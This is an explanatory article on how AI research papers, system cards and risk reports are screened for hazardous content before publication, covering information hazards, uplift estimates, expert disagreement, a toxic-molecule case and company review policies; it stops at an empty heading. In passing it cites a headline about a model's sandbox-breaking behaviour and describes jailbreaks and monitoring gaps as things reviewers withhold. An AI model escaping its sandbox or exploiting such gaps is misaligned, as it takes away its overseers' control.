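# Screening AI research papers, model cards and technical documentation for hazardous content before publication

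## What is screened, who screens it and when

Pre-publication review is a check of a document before its release to decide whether to publish all of it, part of it, a later version or nothing. In artificial intelligence (AI), the documents are research papers and companies' technical reports on their models. Reviewers look for passages that would help someone build a weapon, attack computer systems or break encryption. Companies do much of this review themselves, on their own drafts. Outside experts, conferences and government offices also take part, with varying powers to object.

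Reviewers look for what are usually called information hazards. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of its subtypes are relevant to what an editor can fix. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can exist without specifics. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible helps anyone who is thinking of building one. An attention hazard arises when a writer singles out one especially potent possibility, even if every fact about it is already public. Deleting numbers from a draft removes a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard. A visible deletion can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

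Much of the material screened is dual-use research, which is meant to be beneficial but whose results could also cause harm. For example, a method for finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Reviewers can therefore rarely decide a case by asking what the authors intended.

Biologists and computer security researchers had procedures for handling hazardous research before AI researchers did. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning from them. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They suggested that researchers assess what would happen if a particular capability became widely available, then decide whether and how fully to publish. They framed this as a question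 for research, and asked whether such assessment might be premature while few critical systems relied on AI. A year later OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, and researchers disagreed over the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, recorded that Google had by then announced that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it. By 2026 Anthropic was issuing 200-page reports with chapters on biological weapons and hacking, and the practical question was which sentences to leave out of them.

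### The documents

A machine learning paper often comes with data, code and a trained model. Partnership on AI, a coalition that develops publication norms for the field, points out in its guidance that authors can release each of these separately and in varying detail. For example, code that trains a model on a single chip has far less potential for misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds.

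A model card describes one model for the people who may use it. Mitchell and colleagues (2018) introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* so that buyers and regulators could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. The original card had nine headings, including intended use, training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations (*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, 2024). It was a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), and the worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Such a card contains little for a hazard reviewer to check.

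A system card describes a model, its safeguards and the developer's tests of both. The safeguards need describing because the same model can be released with different ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, but Mythos has looser restrictions for vetted users in biology and cybersecurity. The card is more than 200 pages long and covers catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, the model's conduct as an agent, its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), its possible welfare and its general capabilities.

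In a risk report, a developer assesses how much danger its models pose and explains why it finds that danger acceptable. Anthropic issues a system card with each model release and a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report must set out how the models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities, the protections in place, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. The August 2026 edition had 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

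### The content reviewers look for

Reviewers of these documents watch for a handful of subjects:

- Biological and chemical methods, above all the practical steps between knowing about an agent and producing or spreading it.
- Nuclear weapons information. In the United States some of it is "born secret": it counts as classified from the start, and officials may release it only after a formal evaluation.
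- Software flaws that nobody has yet repaired. Security researchers practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling whoever maintains the software before telling the public.
- Attacks on encryption, the subject of AI-made discoveries in late 2026. A single mathematical result can affect every product that relies on the same method.
- Working ways to defeat a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks. The text of a jailbreak may look harmless, but it can open the way to everything the safeguards block.
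- Details of the safeguards themselves, such as what a filter looks for, where monitoring has gaps, or how a company guards the files that make up a trained model.

A model card can report the results of tests for dangerous capabilities without including the dangerous content. The September 2026 card gives Mythos 5.1's scores on two long virology tasks as 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats 0.80 as a notable level. Specialists also worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated how much it helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic published the ratings and the scale, but not the scenarios. It did name the organism in a defensive exercise, in which teams planned how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Readers can learn roughly how capable the model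 is, but they can't check the ratings against the work the specialists rated.

### One card from draft to release

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model with a 180-page system card. The staff who ran the tests wrote the card, and they want readers to be able to judge the results, so the biology chapter prints a test question with the model's complete answer. The cybersecurity chapter describes an unpatched flaw that the model found in a widely used program. The safeguards chapter quotes the wording that got a tester past the filters. The introduction gives the exact proportions of the training data, and a section on incidents reports that a monitoring system was off for nine days.

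An internal reviewer who did not write the card reads it next and clears most of the pages after a quick look. Partnership on AI recommends this fast sorting because researchers may start to avoid review if it is slow for harmless work. The reviewer holds back the five passages and sends the biology answer to an outside virologist who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The virologist finds that most of the answer repeats textbooks, but that one paragraph resolves a difficulty on which beginners usually fail.

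The company then brings that paragraph to its government point of contact, the named office that receives sensitive findings. The office may know of threats that the company does not. In the United States, only officials with the legal authority may decide to release classified information, so a company that suspects its paragraph contains such information cannot clear it alone. It is often unclear whom to tell about findings that involve neither software nor state secrets. Partnership on AI gives the example of a method for making realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no vendor can repair.

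The authors then redact the five passages as needed. They replace the biology answer with a score and a general description, and mark where they removed text. They withhold the account of the software flaw until the maintainers have fixed it. They share the jailbreak only with the safeguards team and a few trusted researchers. They remove the training proportions but keep the passage about the nine days without monitoring. An executive approves the result, and the company publishes the card on the day it releases the model.

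These steps resemble Anthropic's written procedure for risk reports, except that Anthropic's procedure names no government office. The company's specialists draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. When the company commissions a formal external review, it asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days of sending the report, but it does not yet require the review to finish before the report goes to the board. An outside reviewer can therefore criticize a redaction but cannot stop publication.

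All of this happens late, because the company has already trained the model and run the tests by the time anyone reviews the card. Medical ethics boards examine a study before it starts, and Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that AI researchers might also assess some risks at the outset. They noted that this is difficult because much AI research produces general abilities whose uses nobody can list in advance.

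### The possible outcomes

The invented card shows all five possible outcomes of a review. The developer can publish a document or passage in full (the incident section), redact it (the biology chapter), delay it (the software flaw), restrict it to selected readers (the jailbreak) or withhold it altogether (the model's full biology answer). Whittlestone and Ovadya sort the same choices by content, timing and distribution. A reviewer can combine them, for example, by publishing a short version now, giving vetted researchers the full one, and publishing the rest in a year.

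Authors can redact their work to different degrees. Brundage and colleagues described a range from a vague account of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program in ordinary language), to finished code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less an author shares, the more skill and computing power a reader needs to reproduce the result. This hinders attackers, but also students and defenders with the same limited means. Partnership on AI expects most such measures to delay misuse rather than prevent it permanently.

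### Reviewing a document and testing a model

Document reviewers assess what a text would teach its readers, which is a different job from questioning a model to learn what it can do. The two jobs overlap because testing produces hazardous questions, answers and scenarios, which the model card then has to describe without reproducing.

The same organization may both test models and review documents about them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, as did two other outside bodies, Frontier Design and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also read a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages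 missing from the public one. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula reviewed documents after publication. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, and does not set out to evaluate the models.

Developers decide separately whether to release a model and whether to publish its card. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too capable at hacking for general release. The company still published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview that month. A weak, harmless model could also have a card that is unsafe to publish, if the card quoted something dangerous from the model's test materials.

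### Danger, trade secrets and reputation

A developer may want to remove a passage because it would help an attacker, help a competitor or embarrass the company. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers all three, and his list of types includes intellectual property hazards and embarrassment hazards. Both are real risks to the company, but only danger to other people gives the public a reason to want the passage hidden.

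In the invented card, the reasons for withholding each item are easy to tell apart. The biology answer is dangerous, the training proportions are a trade secret, and the nine days without monitoring are embarrassing. In real documents, several reasons often apply to the same passage. A description of how a filter works would help people evade it and help a rival build one, so a company that wants to protect its engineering can truthfully cite safety. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 against using concerns about misuse as an excuse when the real motive was competition, and asked those who restrict publication to state their reasons openly.

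Anthropic's practice meets that request in part. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the company gave two reasons for its cuts, misuse and commercial sensitivity, in a single sentence that covered the whole document. Readers could not tell which reason applied to which cut, although METR and an internal team saw the missing text and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate. The February 2026 risk report lists an entire appendix as redacted in its table of contents, without giving its title or subject. The current policy goes further by committing Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a risk report and to aim for a brief justification, though the company cautions that many justifications will be very general. It gives legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds, and says the list is incomplete.

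Reputation is not on that list, and Anthropic has published facts that damaged its own. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its contractors for about eleven months. The lapse affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This disclosure is evidence of candor about one lapse, but it cannot rule out others that a company left out of a draft before any reviewer saw it, since such omissions leave no redaction mark. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

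## How reviewers judge whether a text could help someone do harm

After setting aside concerns about trade secrets and embarrassment, a reviewer estimates uplift, which is how much a passage would add to what an attacker can already do. This means comparing what would happen if the text were public with what would happen if it were not, and no one can observe both. The virologist in the invented case made this comparison when she separated one paragraph from the textbook material around it.

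Institutions asked scientists to make this comparison long before there was clear guidance on how to do it. British research funders adopted misuse reviews for grant applications in 2005, but according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, little was published about how people did these reviews in practice. In 2021, Vennis, Schaap and colleagues still found in *Dual-Use Quickscan* that researchers largely lacked concrete instructions, and they offered life scientists a web tool to fill the gap.

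### What kind of information a passage carries

A bakery that doesn't want rivals to copy its bread can illustrate Bostrom's data, idea and attention hazards. The recipe, with exact weights and oven temperatures, is data. The discovery that dough can rise well without kneading is an idea, and a competent rival who hears only that can work out the weights. If a thousand bread recipes are already in print and a critic names the one this bakery uses, the critic draws attention to the right recipe without publishing a new one.

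Bostrom also describes template hazards, which arise when people can copy a way of working, such as a process or an organizational structure. In an AI document, the template might be an account of how testers ran an exercise, including the order in which they tried things, who worked on what, and when they abandoned an approach. Such an account can still be a useful guide after an editor deletes every number from it.

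Bostrom argues that drawing attention to public facts matters because an adversary must search among countless ways to do harm. He gives *Spycatcher* as an example of suppression that backfired. Peter Wright's rather dull book became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### What publication changes for attackers and defenders

Bostrom's types describe how information can do harm, but not how much harm to expect or whether the same information would help people protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for judging these questions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether disclosing a result would, on balance, promote misuse or reduce it. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a reviewer has to weigh those separately.

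The framework starts with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, hearing it from other attackers or reading it in someone else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard the last possibility. If five labs each publish because they expect the other four to, all five will publish and their expectations will prove correct. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

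The reviewer then judges whether attackers could use what they read. This depends on whether they would come across the paper and understand it, and whether it contains nearly everything they need or they would also need money, equipment and years of training. The reviewer also considers defensive knowledge, since a description of a detection system can help someone evade it.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Its limits depend on what is released. The zone extends up to almost everyone else with advanced skills if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have found the result, and down to amateurs if the release is a finished attack program that anyone can run. In an AI paper, the central insight matters most to strong research groups, the code to weaker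 ones, and the trained model to people who cannot afford to train their own. A reviewer who removes the code therefore hinders different people than one who removes the insight.

Reviewers next consider whether publication would help defenders. Reporting a weakness is valuable if it is one of many hidden in a system, but if a technology has a single obvious misuse, warning people about it adds nothing. Publication may also lead more people to work on a solution, provided one is possible. Superficial weaknesses are easier to fix than those in a system's fundamentals, and some attacks would overwhelm any defense.

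Finally, the fix has to reach the people who need it. A company can fix its own website centrally, but a faulty type of door lock has to be replaced by every owner. The greater the potential damage, the more all these answers matter, whether they favour publishing or withholding. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend working through them for each possible form of release, since a paper released without code, or with a defensive tool, may have a different balance of benefit and harm from the full release.

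### Why software is a poor guide to other fields

Disclosure usually improves software security because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Telling the maintainers first and the public later therefore adds little risk and protects many people.

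In biology, several of those answers can be reversed. Shevlane and Dafoe point to viruses that are very hard to vaccinate against, such as HIV. A paper that helps people make such a virus helps attackers, but defenders can't easily use it to develop a vaccine, which would be the main form of protection. If researchers could develop a treatment quickly, the balance might favor publishing. In nuclear engineering, defenders gain even less, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

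A dispute over door locks shows what can happen when someone applies one field's publishing customs to another. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many hotels and offices use. By his own field's customs this was a service, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had himself written that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners could not fix their locks by downloading an update, as software users often can.

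Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed too much from software security, because AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which few would want to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could require monitoring ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

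They were writing in 2020, when the main worry was machine-written text. The AI documents of 2026 cover a wider range, so a single verdict on "AI research" would be of little use to a reviewer. A browser flaw that a model has found is an ordinary software flaw with a maintainer who can patch it, while a biological method in the same system card has no maintainer and can't be patched. A jailbreak falls between the two, because the developer can block it on its own servers but can't repair a model that people have already downloaded.

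### An estimate with invented numbers

Reviewers can make their assumptions explicit by putting numbers on these judgments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 actors are trying to cause a particular harm and have most of the skill they need. Each has a 5% chance of getting the missing step from the text, and there is a 30% chance that the step is unavailable elsewhere. The expected number of added successes is then 20 × 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.3.

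The reviewer proposes cutting one detail, which would lower the 5% to 1% and the result to 0.06. A colleague who has searched the literature thinks there is only a 10% chance that the step is unavailable elsewhere. With that estimate, the uncut text adds 0.1 successes.

| Chance that the step is unavailable elsewhere | Added successes, full text | Added successes, detail cut | Successes the cut prevents |
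|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The cut removes four-fifths of the danger in both rows, so the reviewers can't settle the argument with that proportion alone. They also need to know how much defenders would lose. Suppose the same detail would help defenders prevent 0.15 successes. At 30%, the cut is worth making because it prevents 0.24. At 10%, it prevents only 0.08 and does more harm than good. The break-even point is about 19%. The two reviewers disagree only about whether attackers could find the step elsewhere, but this leads them to opposite decisions.

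Good evidence for this estimate is also hard to get. A search can show that a step is public, but attackers may have worked out an unpublished step and told nobody. The rule about other people's papers also applies here. If the colleague arrived at 10% by assuming that another lab will publish the same result next month, which does happen, Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that assumption.

The other inputs are no more certain. The number of capable actors can grow after publication, because people write manuals and build ready-made tools. Hagendorff (2019) called this "deskilling" in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* and expected it to keep enlarging the group that could misuse machine learning. The calculation also assumes that anyone who receives the missing step will succeed. If only one in ten could complete the other steps, 0.3 would fall to 0.03.

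Even an accurate average can mislead. If there is a 30% chance that none of the 20 actors can get the step without the publication, then publishing adds one success on average in that case and nothing otherwise. The sum also counts every success equally, however much harm it does. Adding 0.06 to the expected number of epidemics would justify giving up a good deal of openness, while adding 0.06 to the expected number of defaced websites would hardly matter.

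### What anyone has measured

In biology, there is little evidence on uplift. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, examined the published tests of eight AI companies. They concluded in June 2025 that the tests did not give strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, although they could not rule it out. A low score on a written test is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret because such tests don't measure manual skill or access to a laboratory.

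Ho and Berg also had trouble interpreting the published figures. In one Anthropic trial, the threshold for serious concern was five times a baseline of 25%. That would be 125% on an ordinary percentage scale, and the model card did not say what scale it used. Ho and Berg accept that some of this vagueness protects dangerous details, but companies also omitted facts that seem harmless, such as who did the testing. Outside reviewers therefore lack figures that might help them judge how much a passage would help an attacker.

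In software, researchers can make the comparison directly. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents known software flaws and asked them to produce working attacks on isolated copies of the programs. The agents tried with and without a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real. Security experts had rated each proof of concept from 1 (shows only that the flaw exists and can be reached) to 4 (is already an attack or very nearly one).

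| Rating of the demonstration | Agent | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

Both agents succeeded on more than half of the level 4 tasks without a demonstration. Giving them a nearly finished attack raised DeepSeek's success rate by 41 percentage points and MiMo's by 19. At each level, the agent that did worse alone gained more from the text, as the Goldilocks zone predicts for actors able to use the text. The samples are small, though, and since the flaws were already public, the agents may have seen some of them in training. An equivalent experiment with a pathogen would itself be dangerous, so reviewers of biological text have to rely on expert judgment.

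### How far experts agree

Experts differ widely when they rate the same work. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) recruited 18 people with experience assessing biological risk and 49 students to assess four past projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. The researchers prepared four to eight pages of background on each project. Participants worked alone through questions adapted from US government guidance. They rated each project's risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight precautions they would recommend. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

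For two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Greene and colleagues found no sign that experts' ratings varied less than students'. The official questions did not seem to help much either. Students rated each project before and after answering them, and on average their ratings barely changed. Experts were also asked what share of current synthetic biology has the potential to be dual-use research of concern, the US government's term for the most worrying dual-use research, and their answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

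The experts also disagreed about remedies. Two experts picked at random gave the same answer on about 60% of the precautions. They agreed 81% of the time about the drastic ones, stopping or modifying the project, mostly because few experts wanted either. They agreed 53% of the time on the six milder precautions, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. One of the six, a plan for communicating the results, could include redacting sensitive information. It is the closest the study comes to document review, and participants endorsed it in 58 of 100 assessments.

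Experts' judgments vary so much that the outcome of a review can depend on who is on the panel. Two of eight experts would have stopped a project that used insects to spread a protective virus among crops. Greene and colleagues calculated that a random panel of five, the minimum size under US policy, would have a 24% chance of including nobody who would have stopped it. For another project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance was 51%.

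Real reviews are probably somewhat more consistent, because panels discuss their cases and can question the researchers, and because Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous. They also asked about whole projects, whereas a document reviewer may have only a paragraph to judge. But the figures are relevant to the hardest part of the job, because borderline cases are the ones that reach a human expert after the quick first sorting.

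Reviewers agree more when they answer narrower questions. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral candidates rated AI answers to 173 hazardous scientific questions. They gave separate scores for "executability" (how completely a reader could carry out the instructions), "net-new risk" (how far the answer went beyond what was publicly available) and overall harm. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk, but only 0.57 for overall harm.

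The two narrower questions are close to two in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework: whether attackers can use the text, and whether they could have got the knowledge anyway. Li and colleagues think the overall score suffers because each rater decides alone how to weigh a detailed but fairly harmless answer against a vague one about something terrible. Reviewers can avoid this by recording the two judgments separately on the review form and leaving the weighing to whoever makes the final decision.

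The raters spent an average of about an hour and a half on each answer, plus more than half an hour on each round of checking. A company could spend that long on a few flagged passages in a system card, but a conference's peer reviewers could hardly do so for every paper. Raters who agree can also still be wrong, since three people who follow the same instructions can make the same mistake.

Software experts have an easier task in some ways because they can run the code, but they still disagree. For *CyberDualEval*, three security specialists independently rated 430 proofs of concept on the four-point scale. Pairs of specialists gave identical ratings 52.5% of the time, and alpha was 0.62. When Saebo and colleagues split the scale at the middle into safe and risky, pairs agreed 82.4% of the time. That is more useful for a yes-or-no decision, but pairs still disagreed more than one time in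 six about whether a proof of concept was safe to hand over.

People who agree on how dangerous a paper is may still disagree about whether to withhold parts of it. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that people also differ over whether holding a result back works and how much power it gives to a few wealthy labs. Others want strict habits now because they expect more dangerous systems soon, so a reviewer who votes to redact may be thinking as much about future papers as about the one under review.

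### What the authors of a toxic-molecule paper withheld

In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference on the misuse of new technology. The small North Carolina company looks for medicines with an AI program that is normally set to avoid toxic molecules. For the talk, chief executive Sean Ekins and scientist Fabio Urbina set it to search for them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic than those weapons. Ekins and Urbina did not make or test any of the molecules.

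Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They reported that it had worked, how little time it took and the general approach, and they warned their field. They withheld the molecules and the details of the method, although they made those details available during peer review.

According to slides by Ekins in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more details after the authors had made their own cuts. Publication took five months, and the journal released the article by accident before telling the authors.

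Urbina and Ekins explained their reasoning in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022). They considered deleting everything and keeping quiet, but the tools and data were freely available, so others could repeat the work and perhaps already had. People also could not prepare for a danger they had never heard of. Urbina worried, however, that "we could inspire instead of prevent." They decided to describe the problem but withhold the results, which Urbina encrypted on a computer with no internet connection. Ekins refused to give the data to White House officials, as he had with other scientists. He thought telling people how to do it was bad enough, and expected that a list of molecules would tempt chemists to go further.

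In Bostrom's terms, the authors withheld the data and published the idea, and worldwide press coverage then drew attention to it. Whether this was sensible depends partly on how dangerous the list of molecules was, and outside experts disagreed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, told Radiolab that the article was too alarmist. She compared the molecules to lists of ingredients for very elaborate cakes, which few people could bake. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons, Researchers Warn*, the cancer researcher Elana Fertig replied that producing candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. Neither expert could examine the molecules, so both had to argue from general experience.

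*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, separates two claims that many of the alarmed responses confused. The exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules, but not that any particular new molecule was toxic. The ease of redirecting the program justified a warning, which could be given without publishing the list of molecules. Publishing the list would have helped other chemists test whether the molecules were toxic, but it would also have given an attacker somewhere to start.

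Publication made defenders more aware of the risk but gave them no equivalent of a software patch. Ekins's slides list a White House briefing, a call from the FBI, and a talk to the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. On his closing slide, Ekins credits publication with more engagement on dual use, but also asks whether it should have happened at all.

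### Harmless facts that become hazardous together

Ekins and Urbina had worked largely with public data and software much like programs anyone could download for free, and the hazard came from combining them. Reviewers meet the same problem in ordinary documents. Suppose a system card mentions that a company switches off one of its monitoring systems for maintenance every month. A job advertisement names the system, and an engineer's conference talk gives the date of the next maintenance. A reviewer could reasonably clear each document, but an intruder who read all three would know when to try breaking in.

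As part of scoring AI answers, Li and colleagues use an automated system that breaks each answer into separate technical claims and searches for each one. The system rates how easily someone could find each claim, then how hard it would be to assemble the scattered sources into the form the answer gives, which they call the "synthesis barrier". An answer can receive a high risk rating even if every fact in it is public, provided it is the first to combine them into a workable procedure.

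The estimate of whether attackers could find a missing step elsewhere also depends on whether reviewers search for individual facts or for the combination. A reviewer who looks up ten facts one at a time may find all ten and conclude that the text adds nothing. It is better to search for a source that already combines them. If there is none, the text may save a reader months of work, and the chance that its contents are "unavailable elsewhere" could be far higher than the ten separate searches suggest.

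AI is changing how much the work of assembling scattered facts matters. Li and colleagues also tested deep research agents, which search the web and compile reports. On average, these scored 32.3% higher for harm than ordinary language models. Part of the difference arose because the agents refused far fewer requests, so it doesn't only measure skill at assembly. But if such agents can gather scattered facts with little effort, a human-written summary adds less than it once did, and each newly published fragment becomes easier to use. A reviewer who relies on the difficulty of assembly to prevent harm would need to check that assumption again with each generation of agents.

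Facts can also accumulate over years and across many authors. Hagendorff distinguishes single inventions from long series of small ones, citing deepfakes as a hazard that built up gradually. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a paper by the family of methods it is likely to lead to. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, one objection was that nobody could easily direct what it wrote, so it would be of little use for disinformation. Researchers began to solve that problem within the year.

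That advice is hard to apply to a single document. A reviewer can compare a draft with what the company has already published, if someone keeps a record, and may learn from colleagues what is coming next, but can't see other labs' unpublished drafts. Nearly every general advance in AI also belongs to some family of methods that a person could misuse, so a reviewer who judged each paper by all the later work that might build on it would approve almost nothing.

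## Review inside AI companies before a paper is released

Reviewers inside a company know more about its unpublished work than outsiders do, but their employer gains from publishing some results and withholding others. Whether their review is about danger rather than the company's interests depends on the company's rules about which work staff must submit, who can refuse it and on what grounds, and whether anyone records the reasons.

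### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, an AI research company, published almost all of its rules in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy covered a narrower danger than weapons or hacking, namely speeding up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Its examples of hazards were code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster. Staff also had to hide Conjecture's use of, or even interest in, any published technique for faster training, because revealing it would draw attention to the technique, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The policy explicitly excluded public relations and reputation.

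Every project had one of three levels of secrecy, and moving to a more open level took more agreement each time.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a list | All project members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Stated groups, such as the company's staff | All project members agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
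| Public | Anyone | Nothing further; the company assumes it can't take the information back |

At the start of each project, the project lead met the "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy, to review what the project covered, where information about it already existed, and who knew or needed to know. Any employee could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show that the case was too complicated to accept at once. Work that might conceivably make AI more capable started as secret by default. If a team wanted to let another person in on a project and any member objected, the question went to Leahy. He could also veto the addition when the whole team agreed.

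A researcher who wanted to publish had much less help. One colleague's refusal was enough to block publication, and the policy provided an adjudicator only for joint projects with other organizations. Even mild doubts add up under this rule. If each of ten team members is 95% likely to agree, and they decide independently, all ten will agree only about 60% of the time.

The case for leaning this way is that a company can publish a withheld result later but can't recall a published one. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how other fields handle dangerous findings, make this point and also show why a company might limit what its own staff know. Suppose each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. If 100 people know it, the chance of a leak is about 39%, and if 500 know it, 92%. (The paper gives 60% for the smaller group,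 but that is roughly the chance that nobody leaks.)

Conjecture kept a list of who knew each secret, and project leads checked the lists every quarter. But it told staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth and keep it out of writing where possible. This makes leaks less likely but leaves little record of why a result stayed secret. Conjecture would fire anyone who leaked on purpose, including executives. Leahy judged whether a leak was deliberate, or his deputy did if Leahy was the suspect.

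### What the large developers have disclosed

Google's public statement is much shorter. The 2019 text that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote lists the main factors in Google's reviews: how the scale of the benefit compares with the possible harm, what the work is and how unusual it is, and what could reduce the harm. Asking how unusual the work is is similar to asking, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, whether attackers could get the knowledge elsewhere. Researchers cannot tell from the list how much each factor counts or who makes the final decision.

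DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, according to Wasil and colleagues. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) credit the committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They also describe AETHER, a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leaders on AI. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions, but these concern posts on Facebook and Instagram rather than research papers.

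Anthropic stated in 2023 that it rarely published work on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Its written procedure for risk reports, described earlier, is far more specific. The best evidence that OpenAI has formal rules comes from former employee Miles Brundage, who wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* in October 2024 that he had helped draft several versions of the company's publication review policies. He was also the lead author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

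Outsiders have long complained that they can't read AI companies' rules for reviewing research before publication. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) noted that some companies reviewed their research but rarely published the details, so it was often unclear whether they considered harm to society, or at what stage. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues expected that most AI companies had policies like Conjecture's but kept them private. Wasil and colleagues, who counted OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the major labs, knew of no lab besides Conjecture that had disclosed one.

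### The disputes of 2025

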